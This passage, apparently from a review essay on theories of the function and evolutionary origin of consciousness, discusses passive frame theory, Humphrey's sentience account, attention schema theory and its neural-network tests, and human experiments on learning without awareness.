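They assume that certain brain structures are enough for consciousness and try to work out what those structures do, but they do not claim to have proved that a phenomenal interface produces experience. They compare this to the work of the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who used the positions of genes on chromosomes to explain why some traits tend to be inherited together, before anyone knew how chromosomes carried heredity. The comparison is a fair defence of starting with an assumption. But Morgan could check his explanation by counting the traits of offspring, whereas Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*,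 sees no available empirical method for determining whether insects are conscious.

The calculation also needs a more exact description. Klein and Barron exclude slime moulds and robot vacuum cleaners because these do not solve the problem in the right way. They exclude the roundworm *C. elegans* because its drives seem to inhibit one another directly, without a common framework for comparing actions. Yet they say the function that an interface computes is still unknown. Until someone specifies it, their reasons for including bees and excluding robots will be hard to assess. Franklin, by contrast, thought a robot might be conscious if it could build a stable world while moving its own sensors.

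### Holding one's breath

A person swimming under water to fetch a coin has a growing urge to breathe in but a good reason not to. Morsella (2005), in *The Function of Phenomenal States*, argues that consciousness evolved to deal with such conflicts, in which different brain systems would use the skeletal muscles in incompatible ways. These muscles move the body and include those used in breathing. Without experience, he thinks, the system concerned with air and the system concerned with the coin could not jointly influence what the swimmer does.

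He arrived at this view by asking which conflicts people are unaware of. Someone who watches a film of a mouth saying "ga" while hearing the sound "ba" usually hears "da", without noticing that the sight and sound conflict. When each eye sees a different picture, such as a house and a face, people see one and then the other, and are unaware of how the brain resolves the conflict. The pupil reflex responds to light, arousal and distance, but it also works unconsciously, and it uses the muscles of the iris, which are not skeletal muscles. Combining different kinds of information therefore does not always require consciousness, which is a useful correction to theories that give integration as its function.

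Morsella, Godwin and colleagues (2016), in *Homing in on consciousness in the nervous system*, call a later version passive frame theory. They imagine a simple mammal resting in a warm cave. It sees the way out but has no reason to leave until it smells smoke. It then leaves hesitantly, because it still wants to stay warm. It experiences the warmth, the opening and the smoke at once, and together these experiences limit what its muscles do. The theory is called "passive" because it gives consciousness a more modest role than reasoning or planning.

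Many conflicts over skeletal muscles do not seem to require consciousness. People use the same muscles to breathe and to talk, and they usually coordinate the two without noticing. Morsella can reply that only conflicts between systems with different concerns require consciousness, but it is hard to say in advance which systems those are. Some experiences, such as the afterimage of a bright lamp, also involve no obvious conflict. Morsella would have to say that they belong to a system that evolved to settle conflicts, even if they settle none themselves.

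Merker explains the urge to breathe differently. Breathing is normally automatic, and in his view it enters consciousness when the gases in the blood reach dangerous levels, because the animal may then have to respond to its surroundings, for example by climbing out of a pit full of carbon dioxide. His explanation works better for someone who is choking. She has no wish to hold her breath, so she has no conflicting plan for the same muscles, but her feeling of suffocation is at least as strong as the swimmer's.

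Morsella's 2005 theory is explicitly about humans, and the animal in the cave is a simplified, human-like mammal. Neither version dates the origin of consciousness. Applying the idea more widely would require a broader category than skeletal muscle, since an octopus's arms have no skeleton.

### Control without open-ended learning

Merker thinks consciousness dates back to the first vertebrates. The first simulated world may have been little more than a flat map of directions on which moving things showed up as spots. On his theory, an animal with such a map, a body to steer and needs to rank would be conscious even if it could learn only simple associations. Klein and Barron also treat the updating of learned values as separate from the interface.

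Such an animal would be consistent with UAL as a positive marker, since lacking UAL does not rule out consciousness. But if the animal was conscious and its kind existed before the first animals with UAL, Jablonka and Ginsburg would be wrong to say that selection for UAL produced consciousness.

To establish this, researchers would need an animal with integrated control and only limited learning. They would also need evidence of its experience that did not already assume a control theory. No animal clearly meets both conditions. Rats without a cortex do not meet the first, because they do as well as intact rats on a number of learning tests. It may be hard to separate control from learning in rats. Merker describes research in which damage to any of several structures, including the superior colliculus, the basal ganglia and the substantia nigra, impaired a wide range of learning. All three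 are parts of his control system.

Insects might be more suitable. A researcher could silence a fly's mushroom bodies, leave its central complex working, and see whether it could still steer towards different goals as its needs changed. If it could, control would not depend on most of what flies can learn. But it would be even harder to tell whether the fly felt anything, because much of the behaviour that suggests feeling in insects involves learning. For instance, the bees that accepted harmful heat for sweeter food chose by colours they had learned. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, review evidence that insects distinguish self from other, predict events and pay attention, but they too say there can be no formal certainty that insects are conscious.

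Tests on people avoid this difficulty, since people can report what they experience. Merker predicts that the midbrain system is involved whenever one conscious content replaces another, even if the eyes stay still. Researchers could test this while someone's experience switches between the house and the face. If the midbrain played no part in the switch, that would be strong evidence against Merker's theory. If it did, that would support his account of human consciousness, but people are open-ended learners, so the result would not settle whether an animal with good control and little learning has any experience.

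## Modelling oneself and others as the function of consciousness

Some theorists connect consciousness with the ability to understand other minds. An antelope, for example, would be safer if it could tell whether a lion had noticed it. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), argues that felt experience gave animals a sense of self, which helped them understand one another. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks people believe they have experiences because the brain models its own attention, and that the brain models other people's attention in a similar way.

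### Helen

Humphrey's theory grew out of his work with a rhesus monkey called Helen. His supervisor, Larry Weiskrantz, had removed her primary visual cortex, and a year later she seemed completely blind. But her optic tectum still received signals from her eyes, and Humphrey wondered why she couldn't use it to see, as a frog does. He played with her, offering treats whenever she tried to use her sight. Within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand. Seven years later she could run around a complicated arena, avoiding obstacles and picking peanuts off the floor, though when she was frightened she stumbled as if she were blind again.

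Humphrey assumes that Helen saw without visual sensations, and he infers that frogs, which also see with the tectum, have none either. Feinberg and Mallatt had argued that a fish with vision as bad as blindsight would soon be eaten. Helen's case weakens that argument, since she learned to move around very well. But nobody could ask her what she experienced, and as her sight improved, it became less obvious that she experienced nothing. Humphrey also thinks that frogs probably feel no pain. Helen's case provides little support for this, because her operation affected only her vision.

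### From a wriggle to a self

The early steps of Humphrey's theory resemble Vallortigara's proposal that sensations began as bodily reactions. He suggests the following sequence:

1. A simple sea animal wriggles in one way when red light falls on it and in another way when it touches salt. Each wriggle suits what the stimulus means for the animal's survival.
2. The brain takes over control of these reactions, but they are still reflexes.
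3. The animal's life becomes more complicated, and it needs a record of what is happening to it. The brain uses an efference copy of its command for each reaction to work out what the stimulus was.
4. Wriggling is no longer useful, but the record still is. The commands now go to the brain's own map of the body instead of to the muscles.
5. This creates a loop between the motor and sensory parts of the brain. Activity can go round the loop and settle into an attractor, a complex pattern that keeps recreating itself.
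6. The brain interprets this pattern as a sensation with a felt quality, such as the redness of red.

Humphrey calls the sequence "something of a try-on" and expects it to be partly right at best. The last step is the hardest to accept. He compares the pattern in the brain to the text of *Moby Dick*, which represents a white whale without being white or whale-like. The comparison explains why nothing in the brain has to be red. But readers of the novel can already imagine a whale, and Humphrey still has to explain how a brain with no felt qualities could come to represent them.

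Humphrey's account of what sensations are for relies on the case of a patient called DB, who had blindsight in half of his visual field after brain surgery. Even when DB correctly guessed what was in the blind half, he didn't feel that he was the one seeing it. Humphrey concludes that someone whose senses all worked like this would have no sense of self. An animal with felt sensations matters to itself. It can also work out that others of its kind have selves, and imagine what they are feeling by putting itself in their place.

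A more recent patient, TN, makes DB's case less convincing. Two strokes destroyed TN's primary visual cortex on both sides. He said he had no visual sensations, but he could walk through a room full of obstacles, identify colours, and comment without prompting on what he perceived. Humphrey suggests that patients like DB fail to recognise what they perceive in the blind half of the field because normal vision in the other half dominates. If so, DB's feeling that he was not the one seeing may have come from that imbalance rather than from a lack of sensation. TN may also have had some faint visual experience that he did not describe as sensation.

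### Why only mammals and birds

Humphrey now distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, or sentience, from cognitive consciousness, which is access to information in a global workspace and makes an animal cleverer. He thinks worms and jellyfish have neither kind; bees, octopuses and frogs have only cognitive consciousness; and dogs, parrots and humans have both. He thinks Helen may have been cognitively conscious of what she saw, because in old films she sometimes stops at an obstacle and leans left, then right, before choosing a way round it.

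Humphrey suspects that sentience arose only with warm-blooded animals, about 200 million years ago. Warm-blooded animals can stay active at night and in winter, and he thinks this independence made a stronger sense of self useful. Warmth also speeds up nerve signals by about 5 per cent per degree, so signals in a brain at 37°C would travel about 2.9 times as fast as in one at 15°C (1.05 to the power of 22). Faster signals would shorten the delay in a feedback loop, which he suggests would make activity more likely to keep circulating.

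The argument from temperature is weak, however. Many lizards bask until they are about as warm as a mammal, yet Humphrey does not think they are sentient. The delay also depends on the length of the loop, which would be short in a bee's tiny brain. Signals travelling at a third of the speed would take no longer to go round a loop a third as long.

Humphrey's behavioural evidence is more relevant. He asks whether animals seek sensations for their own sake, have a lasting sense of who they are, and understand what others feel. He thinks chimpanzees, dogs and parrots do, and lobsters, lizards and frogs do not, but he accepts that this evidence is not conclusive. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, report growing evidence that birds are aware of themselves and of what they sense, though they also think it is too early to draw a strong conclusion. They find that bird brains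 seem to meet the requirements of global workspace theory, but on Humphrey's view this would be evidence only of cognitive consciousness.

### A model of attention

Attention selects a few signals for the brain to process in depth. A sudden bang attracts attention automatically, but someone looking for a friend in a crowd has to direct it. Graziano and Webb (2015) propose in *The attention schema theory* that the brain controls attention better if it has a simplified model of attention, called an attention schema, just as it uses a model of the body to control movement.

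Just as the brain's model of the body leaves out muscles and tendons, its model of attention leaves out neurons. When someone attends to an apple, her brain therefore represents her attention as something without physical parts that has taken hold of the apple. On Graziano's theory, this is why she believes she has a subjective experience of the apple. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) classes the theory as illusionist, meaning roughly that it treats consciousness as people ordinarily conceive of it as an illusion. Graziano prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion", because a caricature depicts something real, here attention. If he is right, an evolutionary theory has to explain only why the model of attention is useful. Anyone who thinks there is more to experience than this will say that he has explained only why people believe they are conscious.

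The theory originally put more emphasis on understanding other people. According to the review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, Graziano and the neuroscientist Sabine Kastner argued that the brain computes its own awareness with the same machinery it uses to compute other people's. Knowing what someone is attending to helps predict what they will do. For example, a person who has noticed the last biscuit is more likely to take it. In later versions, the schema's main advantage is that it helps the brain control its own attention.

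Some evidence for this comes from people. Something they are unaware of can attract their attention, but they cannot then deliberately keep their attention on it or suppress it. However, stimuli people do not notice are often fainter, so the brain may simply have less information about them. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, reviewed experiments designed to rule this out, and still found that awareness was most clearly linked to the control of attention. They do not think this link explains consciousness, because a strong signal might produce both awareness and control without either causing the other.

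### Testing the model in neural networks

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a small artificial network to play a game to test whether a model of attention is useful. A ball fell down a 10-by-10-pixel grid, changing direction at an unpredictable point, and the network had to catch it with a paddle. Random noise filled the grid except in a 3-by-3-pixel window, which served as the network's attention. The network could move this window. A second grid, its attention schema, showed where the window was. The network could earn up to 5 points a game for keeping the ball inside the window.

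After 150,000 training games, networks with the schema scored about 3.5, and networks trained without it scored about 0.4. The networks without the schema could in principle have located the window from the clear patch in the noise, but they mostly failed to learn to do this.

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, replaced the ready-made schema with a marker that the network could move freely. The network learned to use the marker as a rough guide to where its attention was. When the experimenters made the marker move at random, the network's tracking score fell from 3.74 to 0.93 out of 4. Random movement made little difference when every pixel outside the attention window was black, because the window was then easy to see. A model of attention is therefore most useful when attention is otherwise hard to track. An animal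 that mostly attends to whatever its eyes are pointing at might not need one.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the social side of the theory. They trained networks to sort pictures, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks, and trained some of them to predict their own attention as well. Each network then had to classify a record of another network's attention as genuine or shuffled, a task on which guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

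| | Judge with a schema | Judge without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a network with a schema | 80.9% correct | 70.6% correct |
| Judging a network without a schema | 54.6% correct | 52.8% correct |

A schema made a network somewhat better at judging others, but it had a much larger effect on how easily others could judge that network. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict itself becomes more regular. However, the networks with a schema also had a component that switched off some of their attention, and the records showed only the attention that remained. A simpler explanation may be that shuffling is easier to spot in these sparser records, whether or not the network has learned to predict itself. To rule this out, researchers would need a network with that component but no training in self-prediction.

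In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured a picture together and lost reward if they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both had a schema earned an average of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, had already reported preliminary signs that a schema helps agents to coordinate. As Farrell and colleagues point out, though, being easy to predict is probably a disadvantage in competition. An antelope, for example, is easier to catch if the lion can tell which way it will run.

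These experiments are good evidence that a model of attention can be useful, at least to simple networks. They provide no evidence about experience, because the networks would score the same whether or not they felt anything. Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" when asked whether their agent is conscious. The agent has a simple version of the information that, on their theory, makes people believe they are conscious, but this counts as consciousness only if the theory is correct.

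### Bees, fish and solitary octopuses

Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory implies that bees, octopuses and fish that can do unlimited associative learning are conscious, whereas Humphrey's implies that they are only cognitively conscious. Humphrey would also date the first experiences about 300 million years later than Ginsburg and Jablonka do. Ginsburg and Jablonka think human newborns are conscious, while Humphrey thinks newborns probably have blindsight at first, because the visual cortex is still developing, and he is open to the possibility that they do not feel pain.

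Attention schema theory has less clear implications for when consciousness evolved, because researchers would first have to establish which animals have an attention schema. According to the theory, a bee or fish without one would not be conscious, however flexibly it learned. But Wilterson and Graziano's network had only 600 artificial neurons in its three main layers, so a small brain would not obviously prevent an animal from having a schema.

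Jablonka and Ginsburg reply to Humphrey that unlimited associative learning already requires the sense of self central to his theory. They think the abilities he looks for, such as imaginative play and understanding others' emotions, belong to a later stage they call imaginative consciousness. This reasonably explains why dogs and parrots seem to have richer minds than bees, but the reply uses "self" in a different sense from Humphrey's. An animal that learns in this way must distinguish the effects of its own movements from other events, whereas Humphrey means a self that feels its sensations as its own. He could accept everything they say about the learning and still call it cognitive. Jablonka and Ginsburg predict that people with blindsight cannot learn in this open-ended way from things they see only in the blind field, so evidence that they can would strengthen his position.

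Octopuses are a problem for social theories. They live mostly alone, yet they learn well and, in Crook's experiments, valued relief from pain. If they are conscious, their consciousness is unlikely to have evolved for understanding companions. Humphrey replies that octopuses are not conscious. He thinks they are highly intelligent but take no pleasure in sensations for their own sake and do not attribute selves to others. He predicts that if scientists engineered an octopus to be sentient, the new genes would soon disappear because sentience would make little or no difference to its survival.

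But many mammals also live mostly alone, and Humphrey thinks mammals are sentient. He could reply that even a solitary mammal depends on its mother at first, and a mother that can tell what her young feel may raise more of them. This would not apply to octopuses, whose mothers usually die at about the time their eggs hatch. It is a better reply than saying that sentience also helps an animal look after itself, because sentience should then help an octopus too.

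A solitary animal such as an octopus may also have reasons to understand other animals. Jablonka and Ginsburg describe the mimic octopus, which can imitate at least 13 kinds of animal, including sea snakes and flounders. It usually does this to avoid being eaten, but it also imitates a crab to get close to one and attack it. An octopus would have an advantage if it could model attention and so tell what a predator or a crab had noticed. The mimicry alone does not show that octopuses do this, because inherited rules about which shape to adopt might be enough to produce it.

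## Whether people can learn in these ways without awareness

In an experiment that uses masking, a psychologist flashes a picture on a screen and almost immediately covers it with a jumble of shapes, so that the viewer reports seeing only the jumble. If a mild electric shock comes as the picture ends, the viewer's palms may start to sweat whenever the picture appears, although she still doesn't know it is there. Birch and colleagues can accept this, because it is simple conditioning. But they predict that she cannot learn about the hidden picture in any of the ways that make up UAL. For example, she will not learn that it predicts a shock a second after it has gone, or that a second hidden picture predicts the first. She also will not quickly revise the picture's value if it stops predicting a shock.

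Birch and colleagues also predict that people with blindsight cannot learn in these ways about things in their blind field. They reason that the same mechanisms produce experience and make UAL possible, so information that does not reach those mechanisms can contribute to neither. If neuroscientists find a reliable sign in the brain that someone is conscious of a stimulus, it should also appear whenever the stimulus is available for UAL. Birch and colleagues want to test these predictions on people because only people can say what they experienced. They cite only research on trace conditioning to support their claim that such learning fails without awareness.

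### A tone and a puff of air

Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical-Conditioning and Brain Systems*, taught people to blink at a sound that predicted a puff of air to the eye, but not at another sound. In delay conditioning, the sound began just before the puff and the two ended together. In trace conditioning, the sound stopped half a second to a second before the puff. Clark and Squire tested 48 volunteers and four people with severe amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus and nearby tissue. Afterwards, they used true-or-false questions to find out who had noticed how the sounds and puffs were related.

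The people with amnesia learned the delay version at a normal rate but failed to learn the trace version. The volunteers learned the delay version whether or not they had noticed the relationship, but only those who had noticed it learned the trace version. Clark and Squire concluded that trace conditioning requires conscious knowledge and suggested using it to study awareness in animals.

The groups were small. When Clark plots the aware and unaware volunteers separately in *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*, no group has more than seven people. But the same researchers found similar results in other ways. In *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), Clark and Squire gave people a demanding second task to keep them from working out the relationship. The nine who did this task during trace conditioning failed to learn, while the nine who did it during delay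 conditioning learned.

In 2000, Manns, Clark and Squire asked 14 people to press a button whenever they expected a puff of air. Button presses and learned blinks became more common at about the same rate. Another 12 people had to predict their own blinks, and they did not learn. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, suggests that predicting blinks drew their attention away from the link between sound and puff. If so, asking the first group to predict the puff, which was meant to measure their learning of the link, may have helped them learn it.

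The three researchers then tried a simpler version with one tone, with 20 people in each group. They measured what each person knew after ten trials and how often that person blinked at the tone. The correlation between the two was 0.49 in the trace group and −0.13 in the delay group. This fits the theory, but with so few people, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 20.

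Another experiment, from 2001, is harder to dismiss because the researchers did not have to sort people into aware and unaware groups. A tone came with a puff on about half the trials, in an irregular order. After several puffs in a row, people tend to think the next tone will come without one, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. Simple association should make them blink more after such a run, because each pairing strengthens the link. In the trace version, people blinked more when they expected a puff, whereas in the delay version they blinked more after a run of puffs, when they expected one least. If recent puffs had just made people readier to blink, that should have affected the trace version too.

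Other laboratories have mostly failed to find the difference between delay and trace conditioning. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (2011) reports that only aware people learned either version in two experiments using Clark and Squire's procedure. Knuttinen, Power and colleagues (2001) also found learning only in aware people. *Parallel acquisition of awareness and differential delay eyeblink conditioning* found that awareness and blinking developed together in the delay version, as Manns and his colleagues had found in the trace version.

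*The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* (Lovibond, 2013) reports the largest of these experiments, with 166 students. They thought the study was about hearing, and had to match the volume of a tone to one of several spoken letters. In both versions, the puff came 1.25 seconds after the tone began. In the trace version, the tone lasted a quarter of a second and was followed by a second of silence. Some puffs also came without a tone, to disguise the link between tone and puff. Afterwards, Lovibond classed the 114 students who answered at least four of five questions correctly as aware, and the other 52 as unaware. The aware students learned better, by about the same amount in both versions.

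The unaware students still blinked slightly more on trials with a tone, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It shrank further when Lovibond counted people as unaware only if they had scored two or less. He suspects that the original cut-off put some aware people in the unaware group. Unaware people can also be misclassified as aware, because someone who guesses on five true-or-false questions has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four right.

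Birch and colleagues expect simple conditioning to be possible without awareness, so if Lovibond is right, they have drawn the line in the wrong place. It would also be hard to apply the human results to animals, because rats with a severed spinal cord can learn to avoid shocks. Simple learning therefore does not require conscious knowledge in every nervous system, even if people who learn this way usually have it. The same could be true of trace conditioning.

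### Hearing the tone and knowing what it means

The eyeblink experiments have a more basic limitation as evidence for UAL, because Birch and colleagues' prediction is about stimuli that people do not experience at all. The "unaware" people in these experiments heard the tone and felt the puff, but had not worked out that the tone predicted the puff.

Someone can hear a lift bell every morning without realising that it rings just before the lights flicker. If she does not learn to blink at the bell, we cannot infer what she would have learned if she had not heard it. Similarly, the people with amnesia presumably heard the tones as clearly as anyone else, but could not learn the trace version because losing part of the hippocampus had removed a kind of memory without removing experience.

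Birch and colleagues can accept this, because they do not claim that every conscious creature can do trace conditioning. But it means that Clark and Squire's results support their view less strongly. The results may show that people need to know about a relationship before they can learn to respond across a time gap, or that learning to respond helps them notice the relationship. Neither explanation requires the mere experience of the tone to contribute to the learning. *Conditioning, awareness, and the hippocampus*, a commentary on the 1998 experiment, also noted that subjective awareness is difficult to assess and that the result may depend on which response is measured. Blinking and palm sweating may depend on different systems, so awareness might matter for one and not the other.

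### Stimuli that people do not notice

Masking experiments come closer to testing the prediction. The wallaby is from one of them, by Ottmar Lipp and colleagues (2014). As Birch describes it, people came to show signs of fear as soon as the hidden picture appeared. The picture was new to them and had several parts, so Birch thinks the experiment comes close to showing two features of UAL without awareness. However, the shock came as the picture ended, with no gap, and there was no second-order conditioning.

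A picture with several parts is also a weak test of compound learning, because a viewer could learn to fear the wallaby by reacting to any part of it, such as a dark patch in the middle. Testing whether people can learn about an unseen combination would require something like the negative patterning task, with two masked shapes that each predict a shock when shown alone but not when shown together.

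Robert Scott and colleagues (2018) tested another ability that seems to need widely shared information. They paired spoken names with pictures of professions, such as a baker, and made both too hard to perceive consciously. They reported that people still learned which name went with which profession. If this is right, people can link new stimuli from different senses without being conscious of either, which would count against Birch and colleagues' claim that combining information from several senses requires global accessibility. But Scott and colleagues did not test whether people could use the new link to learn a further one, or attach a reward to it and then change its value.

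Evidence is divided on whether people can learn which action to take without awareness. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) showed people masked symbols and let them choose whether to press a button, which could win or lose them money depending on the symbol. People did better than chance, though tests suggested that they could not tell the symbols apart. Lina Skora and colleagues (2021) found no such learning without awareness, and concluded that it requires awareness. If they are right, humans need awareness even for an ability simpler than UAL. Birch noted in 2019 that second-order conditioning might also turn out to require awareness, even with simple and familiar stimuli.

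These experiments depend on reliable checks of what people saw. A common check is to ask people to choose between two possible stimuli and see whether they do better than chance. Suppose someone sees the stimulus on a fifth of trials and guesses on the rest, so that on average she chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time. In a 20-trial test, an experimenter might count people as aware only if they get at least 15 right, which someone guessing on every trial would do about 2 per cent of the time. She would score below 15 and be classed as unaware about seven times in eight. Learning based on the few stimuli she saw would then look like unconscious learning.

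A check can also be too strict. People might do better than chance because unconscious processing guides their guesses, as in blindsight, so excluding them may remove the very people who could learn without awareness. Asking people whether they saw anything avoids this problem, but some say no when they have only a faint impression. Different checks can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether people learned without awareness, even if the learning is the same.

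It also matters whether people are unaware during learning or only when they later respond. Knight, Nguyen and Bandettini, in *Expression of conditional fear with and without awareness* (2003), played people tones that were either just loud enough to hear or slightly too quiet. One tone predicted a burst of loud noise. People expected the noise only when they heard this tone, but their skin responded to the tone even when they didn't hear it. Measuring expectations on each trial, as the researchers did, is a better check of awareness than a questionnaire at the end. But people may have learned the connection from the tones they heard and then shown it in response to the ones they didn't. Birch and colleagues' prediction is about learning, so a test would have to keep people unaware of the stimulus from the beginning.

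There is less evidence from blindsight. In 2003, Alfons Hamm and colleagues reported that a man with damage to the visual cortex on both sides learned to fear a visual signal that came before an electric shock. He startled more strongly when the signal was present, although he did not see it. Birch and colleagues expect this kind of simple learning to be possible without awareness. Someone like him could help test their main prediction if experimenters added a gap between the signal and the shock, or paired the signal with a new one to test for second-order conditioning.

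### Sleepers and unresponsive patients

Researchers can also test people who seem not to be conscious of anything, instead of hiding a stimulus from someone who is awake. Anat Arzi and colleagues (2012) played tones to sleeping people and followed them with pleasant or unpleasant smells. People sniff more deeply at pleasant smells, even when asleep. The sleepers began to sniff differently at the tones alone, and still did so after waking, though they didn't remember hearing them. Because the procedure left a gap between the tone and the smell, Gottlieb counts this as evidence against the idea that trace conditioning requires awareness.

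The lack of memory does not settle whether sleepers were aware of the tones, because people also forget most of their dreams. A sleeper may hear a tone in a dream, learn from it, and not remember it in the morning. For a strong test, researchers would need to wake people immediately after the tones and ask what they had been experiencing. Even then, a sleeper might have forgotten a brief sound within seconds.

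Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues (2009) used the tone and air puff with patients diagnosed as vegetative or minimally conscious. Some learned to tense the muscles around the eye before the puff, despite the gap between the tone and the puff. *Fishnition*, an article about consciousness in fish, cites this kind of result as a reason to doubt the link between trace conditioning and consciousness. It adds that people can learn this way even when a mask hides the signal.

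Bekinschtein and his colleagues concluded the opposite, suggesting that some of these patients were partly conscious but unable to show it. The patients who learned most were also more likely to recover, and healthy people under general anaesthesia did not learn at all. These findings make this interpretation plausible, but they are not independent evidence for the prediction. If researchers use trace conditioning to decide that a patient is conscious, they cannot also use that patient to show that trace conditioning requires consciousness. They need another sign of consciousness, such as the appropriate brain activity when patients are asked to imagine playing tennis.

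### What remains untested

The evidence is very uneven across the five features of UAL.

| Feature | Have researchers tested it without awareness? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novel stimuli | Yes, with masked pictures, symbols and names | People seem to learn about them, though the checks on awareness are disputed |
| Compound stimuli | Partly, with masked pictures that have several parts | People seem to learn, but may be using only one part |
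| Trace conditioning | Yes, though mostly with tones that people could hear | Conflicting |
| Second-order conditioning | Birch knew of no test on people in 2019 | Unknown |
| Flexible values | Birch and colleagues cite no test | Unknown |
| All five together | Birch and colleagues cite no test | Unknown |

The table also shows that the theory is ambiguous about whether each kind of learning requires awareness or only the full set does. Birch and colleagues predict that none of these kinds of learning is possible without awareness, so a single convincing case of trace conditioning with a hidden signal would refute that prediction. But the theory's supporters attribute consciousness to an animal only if it has the whole set. They could therefore give up the stricter prediction and still say that nobody has shown all five kinds of learning to be possible without awareness. That would be reasonable,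 but it would make it harder to infer consciousness in bees or fish from success on one test.

A failure to learn would also be ambiguous. Masking weakens a signal as well as keeping it out of experience, and a weak signal may not support complicated learning. Researchers would need to compare stimuli that affect the senses equally strongly but that people notice on some trials and miss on others. If people learned across a time gap only about the stimuli they noticed, a weak signal would be a less likely explanation for the difference.

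### From human awareness to animal consciousness

Birch later proposed a more modest connection in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. His facilitation hypothesis is that perceiving a stimulus consciously, rather than unconsciously, helps with a cluster of cognitive abilities concerning that stimulus. He includes trace conditioning and the rapid reversal of learned values in the cluster. He thinks these abilities are evidence of consciousness as symptoms are evidence of a disease. One symptom may have another cause, but several together are stronger evidence.

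This is weaker than the claim that UAL requires the hallmarks of consciousness, because it allows some learning of this kind without awareness. For example, suppose that a species is equally likely to be conscious or not, that four in five conscious species can do trace conditioning, and that two in five unconscious species can too. If biologists then find that the species can do it, the probability that it is conscious rises to two thirds. If no unconscious species could do it, the same finding would make it certain that the species is conscious.

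Adding more symptoms helps only if they are fairly independent. If each of the five features of UAL was twice as common in conscious species as in others, and they occurred independently, finding all five would raise the probability that a species is conscious from 50 to about 97 per cent. But Birch and colleagues expect the features to cluster, which would suggest that UAL is a real category. If the features always occurred together, finding all five would raise the probability no more than finding one.

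No experiment on people can establish how likely an unconscious species would be to learn in these ways. Masking experiments compare seen and unseen stimuli in the same human brain, and the unseen stimuli may not reach the systems that do the most demanding learning. In an animal without consciousness, other ways for stimuli to reach such systems might have evolved.

Irvine (2021) argues in *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker* that UAL fails to meet its supporters' own definition of a transition marker and has internal problems. Evidence that learning and awareness go together in people would not show that UAL could never have evolved without consciousness, because other nervous systems might have achieved it differently. Irvine still thinks UAL is a productive starting point for research, and the facilitation hypothesis keeps much of that value without the stricter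 requirement.

Gottlieb thinks even the facilitation hypothesis gives trace conditioning too much weight. He argues that trace conditioning requires an animal to attend to a stimulus and hold it in working memory, which amounts to having it in a global workspace. Birch meant his approach to be acceptable to people with very different theories of consciousness, so Gottlieb asks which theories would treat having a stimulus in a global workspace as evidence of experience.

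Gottlieb requires an explanatory connection between the workspace and experience, because he thinks two things can go together without one being evidence of the other. For example, a man who takes contraceptive pills is very unlikely to become pregnant, but the pills are not evidence that he won't, because they have nothing to do with it. Global workspace theory provides an explanatory connection, and so does Jesse Prinz's closely related theory, in which attention makes perceptions conscious by making them available to working memory. Gottlieb thinks Hakwan Lau's version of higher-order theory might provide one too.

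Other theories do not. According to recurrent processing theory, someone has a visual experience when signals return from higher to lower visual areas, whether or not the information reaches a workspace. Integrated information theory does not assign consciousness a definite psychological function. Merker places consciousness in the midbrain, whereas the human workspace depends on the cortex. Most higher-order theorists would deny that a fruit fly is conscious even if it can learn through trace conditioning, because there is no evidence that flies represent their own mental states.

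This is a good objection to calling UAL neutral between theories, but Gottlieb's standard of evidence may be too demanding. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm although neither causes the other, because low pressure explains both. Learning and experience might likewise have a common cause in the brain. Gottlieb considers this possibility, but doubts that it helps if different kinds of brain can produce consciousness. His argument also depends on using trace conditioning to represent all five features, and the workspace to represent most of the hallmarks. Birch and colleagues can reply that they chose a long list of hallmarks because the whole list is more convincing than any one item. Gottlieb accepts that evidence that holds under only a couple of theories may justify caution in how people treat animals.

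LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, links the problem of testing animals for consciousness to the higher-order theorists' objection that the hallmarks leave out an essential ingredient. People can talk about what they are conscious of, but can respond only nonverbally to things they are not conscious of. Animals respond nonverbally to everything, so their behaviour cannot show which responses involve experience. LeDoux considers complex cognition better evidence of consciousness than reflexes, but says it can also be unconscious.

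LeDoux illustrates this with fear. In his account, a threat sets off freezing and a racing heart through circuits that work alongside those that produce the feeling of fear. A rat may feel something like fear, but its freezing does not depend on the feeling. Following the psychologist Endel Tulving, he also distinguishes three kinds of human consciousness: a tacit feeling of familiarity, awareness of facts and objects, and awareness of oneself as existing over time. He suggests that all mammals might have the tacit kind and that monkeys might also be aware of objects. He bases this on areas of the cortex they share with humans and does not extend it to bees or octopuses.

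Birch and colleagues reply that higher-order theorists have no convincing evidence that their extra ingredient is necessary. This is a fair reply to the theory but a weaker one to LeDoux's point about evidence, which someone could accept without believing any higher-order theory. LeDoux's method has a similar gap, because he can use verbal reports to connect a brain area with awareness in people, but he has to assume that the same area does the same job in a monkey that cannot report anything. He calls his conclusions speculative.

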